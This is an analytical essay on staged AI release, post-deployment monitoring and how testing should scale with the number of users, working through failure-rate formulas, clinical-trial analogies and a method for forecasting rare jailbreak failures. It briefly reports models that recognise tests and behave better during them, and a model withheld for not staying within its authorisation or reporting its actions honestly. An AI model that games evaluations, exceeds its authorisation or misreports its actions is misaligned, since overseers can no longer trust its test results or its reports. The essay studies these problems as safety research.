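By the rule of three, going straight from 10,000 clean tests to a billion conversations could bring up to 300,000 failures. If the developer instead makes each stage ten times as large as the last, starting with 100,000 conversations, the release reaches a billion at the fifth stage. At every stage, if the previous n conversations passed without a failure, the next 10n should bring no more than 30 failures on average. The calculation assumes that the developer notices every failure and that each group of users resembles the next, and both assumptions are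 often false.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company published four versions over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) up to 1.5 billion. Anyone could use each version once it was out. Larger versions tended to write more coherent text, so OpenAI could look for misuse of a weaker model before it published a stronger one.

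Between stages, OpenAI worked with four research partners. One studied how terrorists might misuse the model, and another studied how easily its text could deceive people. OpenAI's own staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing misuse, and a few explicit plans for it, but no direct misuse on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this search could not rule out misuse by the most skilled attackers, such as state-sponsored groups, who are hard to observe.

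OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later said that the company had treated GPT-2 with outsized caution because it expected highly capable AI to arrive in a sudden jump. The company now expects gradual progress and favours iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of improving models and using the lessons from each to make the next one safer.

Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI during the GPT-2 release and later led its policy research, disputes this history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports him saying that the caution had nothing to do with expecting a jump, and that the release was an early case of iterative deployment. He worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would stop it from releasing models. We can't tell from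 GPT-2 who is right, because there would have been little misuse whether the model was harmless or the precaution worked.

Iterative deployment also relies on a bolder inference than staged release, because it uses evidence about one model to judge a different one. A staged release uses that evidence to decide how many more people should have the same model. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, which may not be practical for OpenAI. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, sees the biggest danger in a sudden jump in ability, which a developer could fail to anticipate when the stakes are highest.

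### How large the next group should be

Gradual release is common in ordinary software. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, give the example of Apple's App Store, which can spread an app update over seven days on a fixed schedule. At each stage, companies typically choose at random which users get the update and compare them with users who still have the old version. Companies often improvise their rules for how fast to expand, so Li and colleagues propose a formula that limits the risk of "ruin", meaning a total loss larger than the company is willing to bear.

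The method has four steps:

1. The company chooses a measure of how well the product works for each user. It sets a budget, B, for the total loss it will accept on that measure, and a tolerance, δ, for the chance of exceeding the budget.
2. It divides the tolerance among the stages. If each of T stages has a chance Δ of breaking the budget, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − Δ)^T. Setting this equal to δ gives Δ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T). With a tolerance of 5% and ten stages, Δ is about 0.5%.
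3. After each stage, it compares the users who had the new version with those who did not. It then updates its estimates of the average effect and of how much budget remains.
4. It admits the largest group that keeps the next stage's chance of breaking the budget at or below Δ, up to half of the users. If no group meets this condition, it admits nobody.

The formula keeps the first stage small when the company knows little about an update's effect. Li and colleagues simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users, a budget of 500 units, a tolerance of 5% and almost no prior knowledge of the effect. Splitting the tolerance equally gives each stage 0.5%, and the formula then admits 13 users to the first stage. This is because there is about a 0.5% chance that the average loss is worse than 36 units per user, and 14 users losing that much would exhaust the budget. Later stages can grow quickly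 once real results narrow the range of likely effects.

In four simulated settings, each run 5,000 times, the releases exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time. In a fifth setting, where the update's effect got worse at every stage, the method failed to control the risk because it chooses the size of each group from the results of earlier ones. Trager and thezvi see the same weakness in iterative deployment.

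Li and colleagues also applied the formula to data from a six-stage release at LinkedIn. The company's data scientists had not set an explicit risk budget, but their schedule roughly matched one that the formula produces with part of the budget reserved for later stages. An auditor might therefore be able to infer from an AI developer's release schedule how much risk the developer was accepting.

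The method would need changes before a developer could rely on it for severe harms. It works from averages, and a harm that affects one user in a million would probably not appear in the early groups. The formula would then show no loss and let the release expand. The developer could guard against this by starting from a pessimistic estimate of the harm. The method also assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on who else has the product, which is false if users can use the product to harm others.

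### Restricted first releases in 2026

Several leading AI models had restricted first releases in 2026. In June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before the public. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* reports that there were 20 partners and that the US government had asked for the limit and approved the partners. OpenAI objected to this becoming normal practice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he did not like the government picking the customers.

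In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations in one of its access programmes. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days". According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), businesses got access first so that they could address security vulnerabilities, and the approach resembled Anthropic's restricted release of its model Mythos.

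A head start of this kind can prevent harm even if the first users report nothing to the developer, because it gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. But a few days of use by selected organisations is weak evidence of how a system will behave with a billion people.

OpenAI came closer to making a model's reach depend on evidence when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. The model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult tasks, so the company gave up a real improvement by not releasing it.

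A developer's own staff can also serve as a first stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited, monitored internal use of a model that can work alone for long periods. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that covers whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the following several weeks. This is a company's account of its own success, but it shows a developer using a small first stage to find problems while it could still withdraw the model from everyone who had it.

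### The case for monitoring

Small stages protect people only if someone notices what goes wrong in them. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that information from before a release cannot fully predict a system's effects, because these depend on how people use it and what they connect it to. Dunlop wrote the paper while at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI. The three want governments to bring together information on:

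- which companies and industries have built a model into their products;
- how people use those products, from logs, feedback and field tests; and
- the incidents and wider social effects that follow.

Linking these sources could expose problems that no single source would show. For example, usage data might show that many employers screen CVs with the same few systems. No employer could detect this monoculture by testing only its own hiring.

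Other industries offer some support for this view. The US drug regulator monitors medicines after approval and can add warnings or remove a product from the market. Stein and colleagues say that accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. They also say that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. Collecting reports therefore achieves little unless someone is ready to act on them. They leave how well different kinds of AI monitoring work to future research.

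Monitoring raises problems that testing mostly avoids. People put private information into their prompts, so reading logs may require their consent or careful anonymisation. Criminals could learn what works from details of incidents, and usage figures could help competitors. AI companies hold much of the data but have limited incentives to share it, so Stein and colleagues want governments to take the lead.

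Professional evaluators have similar doubts about tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Some evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. Monitoring ordinary use might solve that problem, whereas more tests of the same kind would not.

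Other evaluators quoted in the same article complain that they had too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with Astra before its release, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. This is a reason to give testers more time, but it doesn't show that the failures they missed were impossible to find. These evaluators don't dismiss testing, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, calls test results some of the best evidence the industry has.

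### Fifty failures or three thousand

A calculation shows how staging and monitoring work together. Suppose a chatbot will have a billion conversations a day at full release and fails in one of every million conversations. The developer notices the fault after 20 reports, then needs three days to fix it. Assume for now that users report every failure immediately.

At full release, the chatbot fails 1,000 times a day. The 20 reports arrive within half an hour, but 3,000 more failures occur during the three days of repair, for a total of 3,020. If the developer first opens the chatbot to 1% of that use, it fails ten times a day. The 20 reports then take two days to arrive, and 30 more failures occur during the three days of repair, for a total of 50.

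Now suppose that users report only one failure in a hundred. The chatbot has to fail 2,000 times before the developer has 20 reports.

| | 1% stage | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Time to notice if users report every failure | 2 days | 29 minutes |
| Failures before the fix | 50 | 3,020 |
| Time to notice if users report 1 in 100 | 200 days | 2 days |
| Failures before the fix | 2,030 | 5,000 |

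In general, the number of failures before a fix is k/r + F × d, where k is the number of reports needed, r is the share of failures that users report, F is the number of failures per day and d is the number of days needed to respond. A smaller stage reduces F but not k/r, so it reduces the failures that happen during the repair but not those that happen before anyone notices the problem. Releasing to 1% of users cuts the total by a factor of 60 if users report every failure, but only by a factor of about 2.5 if they report one in a hundred.

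Even that smaller benefit depends on keeping the stage open for 200 days, which few developers would do. If the developer expanded after two weeks, the chatbot would have failed about 140 times, with only one or two failures reported. The fault would remain in the full release, and the total would be about 5,000, the same as without a stage.

By the same formula, when users report few failures, getting more of them reported helps much more than responding faster. If users report one failure in a hundred, responding in one day instead of three cuts the total in the 1% stage only from 2,030 to 2,010. Raising the share reported to one in ten cuts it from 2,030 to 230 and the time to notice to 20 days. Faster response makes a larger proportional difference when users report every failure, cutting the total from 50 to 30. Automated monitors could also help by finding failures that users never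 mention. OpenAI has a rapid-response process for newly discovered jailbreaks, according to NDTV Profit, but responding quickly doesn't shorten the time before someone discovers them.

### Who goes first

The example assumes that early users are typical. This is roughly true when the groups are large and chosen at random, as in ordinary software releases. The organisations that got GPT-5.6 and Astra first were far from a random sample.

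Suppose the fault affects only teenagers, and spoils one in 100,000 of their conversations. If teenagers account for 10% of conversations at full release, the overall failure rate is still one in a million. But if they account for only 1% of conversations in the first stage, the chatbot will fail once a day in that stage instead of ten times. Even if every failure is reported, the developer will need 20 days to collect 20 reports. A stage open only to businesses might have no teenagers, in which case it would not reveal the fault however long it lasted.

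Random selection could give a dangerous system to someone who wants to misuse it. Vetted partners are safer first users for a model with strong hacking skills, but a developer learns little from their good behaviour about what attackers will try. The developer could start with vetted partners and then admit a random sample of the public before everyone else. It would need enough time to learn from the second group, and the few days planned between Astra's release to its first users and its release to paying customers left little time for that.

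### The risk to early users

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, described OpenAI's approach to Nolan as "reckless experimenting on the public". He said no other industry would be allowed to do this. Drug companies do test new medicines on people in stages, but their volunteers know they are in a trial and have agreed to it. Someone whose chatbot updates overnight may not know that the model is new or that most other users do not have it yet.

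How unfair this is depends on how well the monitoring works. In the example, each conversation is as risky in a 1% stage as it would be at full release. If users report every failure, early users face that risk for five days, compared with about three if everyone had the chatbot at once. If users report one failure in a hundred, early users face it for 203 days. A developer with poor monitoring therefore exposes its first users to the risk for much longer, and has a stronger duty to tell them so and let them decline.

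### Harms that take longer than a stage

Staged release works best for faults that show up quickly. If people take 90 days to become dependent on a chatbot, and the first stage lasts a week before full release, everyone else will have used it for up to 83 days by the time the first users show signs of dependence. A larger first group would not shorten the 90 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says that substantial research on how AI systems affect society usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

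Longer stages would catch more of these harms, but they would also delay the benefits of a good system. A developer could instead expand the release while keeping a small random group on the old version for a year, then compare the two groups, which is impossible once everyone has the new model. But people in the comparison group might switch to a competitor's chatbot, and most users would still be exposed to the harm before the developer learned of it.

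### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can withdraw a model only while it controls every copy. In June 2026, according to NDTV Profit, Anthropic suspended its most capable models after the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. It could not have done this if people had already downloaded the weights. A developer that finds a fault in published weights can release a corrected version, but the old copies still work, so d in the formula has no upper limit.

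Open models are also harder to monitor. Stein and colleagues point out that cloud companies can still collect usage data when they host an open model for others, but that such data is difficult to collect at scale when individuals run one on their own hardware. Users can also modify the model, and tests of the original version alone would miss the dangers this creates. OpenAI says that a developer deciding whether to share weights should consider how a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, including by training it further.

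A developer can still offer a hosted version first and publish the weights later. Stability AI planned to do this in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. With GPT-2, OpenAI instead published the weaker versions first and used the months between releases to study the stronger ones. But students replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI published the largest version, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that withholding that version could no longer keep the technology from anyone determined to build it.

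## How much more testing a larger release justifies

Supporters of all three views want some testing before release, but they disagree about how much more a larger audience justifies. If a system's use grows a hundredfold, the developer might need a hundred times as many tests, ten times as many, or no more. The number depends on what the tests have to achieve and how quickly they stop revealing new faults.

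Let n be the number of tests, c the cost of each test, N the number of conversations people will have with the released system in a year, and L the loss from one failure. The table uses c = $1 and L = $100. These amounts are invented, so the last column is more informative than the others.

| The developer's situation | Tests for 10 million conversations | Tests for 1 billion conversations | Increase |
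|---|---|---|---|
| It must show that there will be no more than 100 failures | 300,000 | 30 million | 100 times |
| It is looking for one defect that spoils 1 in 10,000 conversations | 23,000 | 69,000 | 3 times |
| It is removing many faults, and each new test achieves less | 32,000 | 316,000 | 10 times |
| The same, but testing also delays the release | 31,000 | 164,000 | 5 times |

### Showing that harm stays under a limit

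If a regulator accepts at most H failures a year from a system used N times a year, the H/N rule and the rule of three require n = 3N/H tests without a failure, so the number of tests increases in proportion to use.

This requirement is strict because a system can meet the limit and still be likely to fail the tests. A system with a failure rate of exactly H/N would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3N/H tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower. If the developer allows one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a system with a billion conversations needs 47 million tests instead of 30 million.

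The number of tests needed stops growing if H rises in proportion to N, as it would under a rule that self-driving cars must kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Suppose human drivers kill one person in every 100 million miles, to use a round figure. A manufacturer would need 300 million test miles without a death, whether it planned to sell a thousand cars or a million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance, and 10,000 cars would take 50 days. If the manufacturer changed the software during testing, it would have to decide how many of the earlier miles still counted.

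### Looking for one defect of known frequency

A developer that knows what it is looking for needs far fewer tests. If a defect causes failures in a share p of conversations, the probability that n tests all miss it is about e^(−pn). Over N conversations, a missed defect causes Np failures, which cost NLp if each failure costs L. If each test costs c and the developer removes the defect whenever a test reveals it, the expected total cost is cn + NLp·e^(−pn).

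One more test costs c and reduces the expected loss by NLp²·e^(−pn). Testing is worthwhile until these are equal, which happens at n = (1/p) × ln(NLp²/c). The number of worthwhile tests therefore grows with the logarithm of N. With p at 1 in 10,000, a hundredfold increase in use adds about 46,000 tests, whatever the initial level of use.

In the example, the expected number of failures after testing is 100 for both systems. The developer of the larger one can keep expected failures at the regulator's limit with 69,000 tests instead of 30 million because it already knows the defect's frequency and has no other defects to worry about. This is roughly the position of a developer checking whether a fault from an earlier model has come back, but not of one looking for unfamiliar faults. The average of 100 failures also includes a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tests miss the defect and it spoils 100,000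 conversations.

Below a million conversations, the formula gives zero tests for this defect. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* finds a similar threshold in medicine. In its example, if fewer than about 3,000 patients will ever need a treatment, it is best to run no trial and for doctors to rely on what they already believe. Applying this reasoning to AI would require the same limit on individual risk that the H/N rule needs for small systems.

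### Removing many faults of unknown frequency

Most developers face many faults and do not know how often each one occurs. Testing tends to find the common faults first, so the failure rate falls quickly at the start and slowly later. A simple model is that the failure rate after n tests, and the repairs that follow them, is A·n^(−b), where A sets the overall level and b sets how quickly the rate falls with further testing. Halving the failure rate takes twice as many tests if b is 1 and four times as many if b is 0.5.

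The total cost is now cn + NLA·n^(−b). One more test costs c and reduces the expected loss by about bNLA·n^(−b−1). Setting the two equal gives n = (bNLA/c)^(1/(1+b)), so the best number of tests grows in proportion to N^(1/(1+b)). A hundredfold increase in use justifies 10 times as many tests if b is 1, and about 22 times as many if b is 0.5. The increase is larger when b is lower because the value of an extra test declines more slowly as tests are added.

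The total number of failures still rises under this rule. With A and b both equal to 1, as in the table, the smaller system has about 316 failures a year and the larger one about 3,160, because the larger system has a hundred times as many conversations and each is a tenth as likely to fail.

A regulator with a fixed limit would not accept this. To keep expected failures at H, the developer would need n = (NA/H)^(1/b) tests. The number of tests grows in proportion to N if b is 1, but with the square of N if b is 0.5. In the second case, a hundred times as much use would require 10,000 times as many tests. When returns to testing diminish this quickly, increasing tests in proportion to use is not enough to keep expected failures at H.

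### How quickly returns diminish

The value of b therefore matters, and there is some evidence about it from conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, report test data from a command and control system whose developers tried to repair each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew by a factor of 11.7, but the average time to the next failure grew by a factor of only 3.65. That implies a b of about 0.53. With that value, a hundredfold increase in use would justify about 20 times as much testing. The data come from one program and the reliability estimates from one statistical model, but Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen diminishing returns in their own work.

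They attribute the pattern to differences in how often faults cause trouble. In data Adams published in 1984 on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. As Fenton and Neil (1999) summarise it in *Software metrics*, Adams's wider finding was that a small proportion of the hidden faults causes most of the failures in use.

A fault that causes one error in every 5,000 years of running time hardly matters in a program that runs on 100 machines, where it would cause one error every 50 years. On a million machines, it would cause 200 errors a year. Testing is a poor way to find such a fault, because a single machine would have to run for about 5,000 years. Among a million users, one would run into it within about two days, but would still have to notice and report it.

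In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive an upper limit on the expected failure rate after testing. A fault that occurs at rate λ survives n tests with probability e^(−λn), so on average it contributes λ·e^(−λn) to the failure rate after testing. Common faults contribute little because testing has probably removed them, and very rare faults because they seldom occur. The contribution is largest when λ is 1/n, where it equals 1/(e·n), with e about 2.718. If the system started with m faults, the expected failure rate can be no higher than m/(e·n), whatever the rates of the individual faults. A developer that plans for this worst case should therefore take b as 1.

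The limit holds only if the developer repairs each fault as soon as it appears. If a fault has to cause d failures before anyone can diagnose it, the limit is d times higher. A bad repair can also introduce a new fault. Bishop and Bloomfield compared their theory with failure records from several industrial systems, including telephone switches. In one generation of switches, the failure rate fell from about one a day to about one a year. A refined version of the theory, given the starting rate, predicted this fall to within a factor of three.

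Their method also shows how b depends on the mix of faults:

| Faults in the system | b after long testing | Testing justified by 100 times the use |
|---|---|---|
| Littlewood and Strigini's example | about 0.53 | 20 times as much |
| Equal numbers of faults in each tenfold range of rates | 1 | 10 times as much |
| Rates that follow an exponential distribution | 2 | 5 times as much |
| All faults equally common | no fixed value | grows with the logarithm of use |

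Two other sources are consistent with the second row. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) builds on an observation at Siemens and elsewhere that the failure rates of successive faults tend to fall by a constant factor. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli found that the same pattern fitted six experimental programs. In one of them, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter. If each repair cuts the failure rate by a constant factor and lengthens the wait for the next failure by the same factor, b is close to 1.

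Language models may behave differently from conventional programs, in which repairing a fault leaves most of the code unchanged. Training a model to handle one failed prompt can also remove related failures that no test found, which would raise b, or create failures elsewhere, which would lower it. Bishop and Bloomfield also describe an extreme case in which a program has infinitely many infinitely small faults, so testing and repair leave its failure rate unchanged. A model might come close to this case if it had a huge variety of jailbreaks, each very unlikely to occur to any one tester, and its developer could only block them one at a time.

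### What clinical trials suggest

Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem for decades. Doctors use a trial to learn which of two treatments is better, but some of the people in it receive the worse one. A larger trial makes the choice for everyone else more reliable but leaves fewer people to benefit from it.

*Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) shows that the best size for a trial grows as the square root of the patient population when that population is large. In the paper's simplest example, 100 patients have a disease and the standard treatment works half the time. If doctors know nothing about a new treatment's success rate, the best trial has nine patients. In an example based on a vaccine for Navajo children, the population is 108,000 and the best trial gives 3,162 children the vaccine and 1,585 a placebo.

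The square root arises because a trial of n patients is likely to pick the wrong treatment only when the two treatments differ by about 1/√n or less. The chance of a difference that small is proportional to 1/√n, and so is the harm to each patient from picking the wrong treatment. The expected loss for each future patient is the product of the two, so it is proportional to 1/n, which is the case of b = 1.

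A more cautious planner would choose a larger trial. *How Much to Experiment?* (Kawato and Sakaguchi, 2026) calculates trial sizes that limit the worst-case loss, given a maximum possible difference between the treatments. When the population grows from 200 to 5,000, or 25 times, the best trial becomes 8 to 11 times as large, depending on that maximum, while a square-root rule would make it 5 times as large. The best trial size grows roughly as N^(2/3), as it does with b = 0.5, because in the worst case the treatments always differ by the amount that causes the greatest loss.

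Kawato and Sakaguchi also find that a trial comparing two treatments on equal groups should never include more than a third of the population. When the difference is very hard to detect, a trial of m people from a population of N improves the choice by an amount proportional to √m, and the remaining N − m people benefit. The total benefit is therefore proportional to (N − m)√m, which is largest when m is N/3. For an AI developer, this limit applies to experiments on users, such as giving a new model to half of a group. It does not apply to tests on stored prompts, which expose nobody to harm, so developers can run far more of them.

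These trials are designed to reach a good decision rather than to provide proof. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) reports that a trial large enough for a nearly optimal decision is much smaller than one that meets conventional statistical standards. In one example from Stallard and colleagues, the best trial would recommend a new treatment with no net benefit 39% of the time. That error rate is tolerable because a patient loses little by taking a treatment about as good as the alternative, but it would not be if an error meant releasing a system that could cause a disaster. The square-root rule therefore suits everyday faults better than catastrophic ones. Stallard and colleagues say that statisticians including Anscombe and Colton have proposed trials like these over some 50 years, but that researchers have very rarely used them,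 even in medicine.

A developer must also decide whether to run a few large tests or many small ones. Azevedo and colleagues studied this choice for companies that test product ideas on their users. According to *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), they found that a company should spread its users over many small experiments if a few ideas are likely to be far better than the rest. If extreme results are unlikely and users are few, putting all the users into one experiment can be best.

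A few failure modes probably cause most of the harm. Running many small tests would help to find serious failures that are fairly common, but would do little about the rare ones. A very good product idea shows up in a small experiment because it noticeably improves the average result, whereas a severe failure that affects one conversation in a million does not show up.

### The cost of delay

So far, the cost of a test has not depended on how many people are waiting for the system. But if testing postpones the release, those people lose the benefit they would have had in the meantime. Let v be the benefit lost by running one more test, divided by the number of conversations N. The total cost of a test is then c + vN, and the best number of tests is (bNLA/(c + vN))^(1/(1+b)). When N is small, c is much larger than vN, and the best number of tests grows with N as before. When N is very large,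 vN is much larger than c, so N cancels out and the best number of tests levels off at (bLA/v)^(1/(1+b)).

Suppose each conversation is worth 10 cents more to the user than whatever they would have used instead, and the developer can run 100,000 tests a day. With 10 million conversations a year, the delay from one more test deprives users of about 3 cents of benefit. With a billion, they lose $2.74, which is more than the $1 the test costs. If b is 1, the best number of tests never exceeds about 191,000, or about two days of testing, however popular the system becomes.

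The ceiling depends heavily on the speed of testing. A developer that could run a million tests a day would have a ceiling of about 604,000, and its users would wait less. Many tests of a chatbot can run at once, so delay is a weak reason to run few of them. Delay is a stronger objection to studies that follow people over months, which extra computers cannot speed up. But for those studies, the harm avoided by waiting and the benefit lost by waiting both grow with the number of users, so that number does not affect whether to wait.

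A developer's lost sales differ from its users' lost benefits. If people already have a similar chatbot, v includes only the improvement over it, which may be small. Staged release also reduces the benefits lost to delay, because some people can use the system while testing continues.

### When tests cannot supply the proof

For some systems, the required failure rate is so low that no realistic number of tests could demonstrate it. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered aircraft software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, a system that just met this standard would run for more than a million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

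Repairing faults during testing does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program and estimated that it would take 340,000 years just to find the last fault that had to be removed.

Littlewood and Strigini discuss a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft systems. The limit is this low partly because the systems are used so widely. A system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

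They also consider a tester who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees no failures in n tests. For this tester, the probability that the next N uses will also be free of failures is n/(n + N). After 10,000 clean tests, a developer has even odds of getting through another 10,000 conversations without a failure, but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through a billion. Even odds for a billion conversations would require a billion clean tests, so the testing needed again grows in proportion to use.

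Other evidence can help, but less than one might hope. If a company's methods have produced ten highly reliable systems in a row, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of being highly reliable. That falls far short of the confidence needed for an aircraft, and it assumes that the next system resembles the others. Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs and small changes to trusted products, but frontier AI models are not developed in either way. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing while accepting that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability.

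Testing is more practical for systems that people use rarely and developers can test quickly. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, software that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing. If it received one input a month, and each test still took a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. They warn that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to run, and that checking the answers also takes time.

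The difficulty of testing therefore depends on how fast a developer can run tests compared with how fast people use the system. A developer that could run 100,000 tests a day would need about 27 years to match one day's use of a chatbot that has a billion conversations a day. An AI system that an emergency service consulted once a month would be much easier to test to the same standard, provided the testers could imitate real emergencies. Developers could also narrow the gap between testing and use by learning more from each test, for example by forecasting rare failures from common ones.

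### What each view needs to be true

The case for testing in proportion to reach is strongest when society sets a fixed limit on total harm and the developer knows little about the faults it is looking for. If the aim is instead to balance the cost of testing against the harm it prevents, testing should still grow with reach, but more slowly.

In the danger-based view, the important quantity is the total loss, NL. If one malicious user could do most of the possible damage, NL eventually stops growing as reach increases, and so does the best amount of testing. A larger possible catastrophe still justifies more tests. If b is 1, a catastrophe 100 times as large justifies ten times as many tests.

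Staged release and monitoring lower N. The formulas assume that a fault missed by the tests continues all year. If monitoring led to a repair within three days, only about one conversation in 120 would be exposed to the fault, and the best number of tests would fall by a factor of 11 if b is 1. Testing would still grow with the square root of use, but from a much lower starting point. There is no such saving for faults that monitoring cannot detect or for irreversible harm.

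AI developers could measure b directly by testing a model in batches, making repairs after each batch, and then measuring the failure rate on new prompts not used in the repairs. If 100 times as many tests cut the failure rate a hundredfold, b is 1; if they cut it only tenfold, b is 0.5. Developers would need to measure b separately for each kind of failure, because they might fix bad medical advice quickly but jailbreaks slowly. They would also learn little this way about failures too rare to measure.

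Counting the faults that testers find would not be enough. Fenton and Neil describe two releases of a large commercial system in which almost all the faults found before release were in parts of the software that later had almost no failures in use. They suggest that those parts may have been tested more thoroughly, but nobody had recorded how much testing each part received. If an AI developer published only the number of failures it had found, outsiders would likewise be unable to tell how thoroughly it had tested the system.

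Developers can also measure the speed of monitoring from the dates when failures began, were discovered and ended. But no experiment can determine the value of H. Until a regulator chooses a figure, two developers could agree on every measurement and still disagree by a factor of 100 about how many tests to run.

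## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

The rule of three calls for so many tests partly because it treats every test as a pass or a fail. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries will usually pass a single test, just like a prompt that never gets one. A tester who measured how close each prompt came to causing a failure would learn more from each test. A few hundred prompts might then be enough to forecast the worst failures among many thousands, and testing would not have to grow in proportion to the number of users.

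### How likely a prompt is to cause a failure

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given unwanted behaviour each time someone sends it.

Many prompts that look safe when tested once have a small elicitation probability. As a result, when Angell and colleagues took 10,000 answers to each harmful request instead of one, the share that Llama 3.1 8B answered harmfully at least once rose from 1.6% to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, also scored 1.6% on single answers but reached 63.9% after 10,000, so testing with single answers missed the difference between the two models.

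In February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to forecast failures from these probabilities. Their main forecast is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts that people send after release.

### Fitting a line and extending it

The method has five steps:

1. The tester collects a small set of prompts from the same source as the prompts expected after release, and measures the elicitation probability, p, of each.
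2. The tester converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p. It is −2.63 when p is 1 in a million, −1.53 when p is 1 in 100, and 0.37 when p is 1 in 2.
3. The tester takes the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about 1 prompt in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, about 2 in 1,000 score as high as the next, and so on.
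4. If S is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the tester fits the straight line log S = aψ + b to these ten points. The slope, a, is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. To forecast the worst of n prompts, the tester finds the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability as p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of a large number of random values follows one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the values came from. For the Gumbel type, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Anthropic gives an intuitive argument that elicitation scores should be of the Gumbel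 type, based on the regular way language models improve with training, and relies on experiments to check it.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives a line with a = −8 and b = −27.9. These numbers are invented.

| Number of prompts | Forecast score of the worst prompt | Forecast chance that it causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 97 million |
| 1,000 | −2.62 | 1 in 980,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 31,000 |
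| 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 1 million | −1.76 | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | −0.90 | 1 in 12 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no failures. But the forecast from the line is that a release with a billion prompts will include one that the model fails on about once in 12 tries.

Averaged over all prompts, the same line implies a failure rate of about 1 in 32 million, or 31 failures in a billion conversations. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure are consistent with as many as 3 million failures. But about 96% of the 31 failures would come from the riskiest 0.1% of prompts. The tester has almost no data on such prompts, so the forecast of 31 depends on the line staying straight in that range.

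### How accurate the forecasts were

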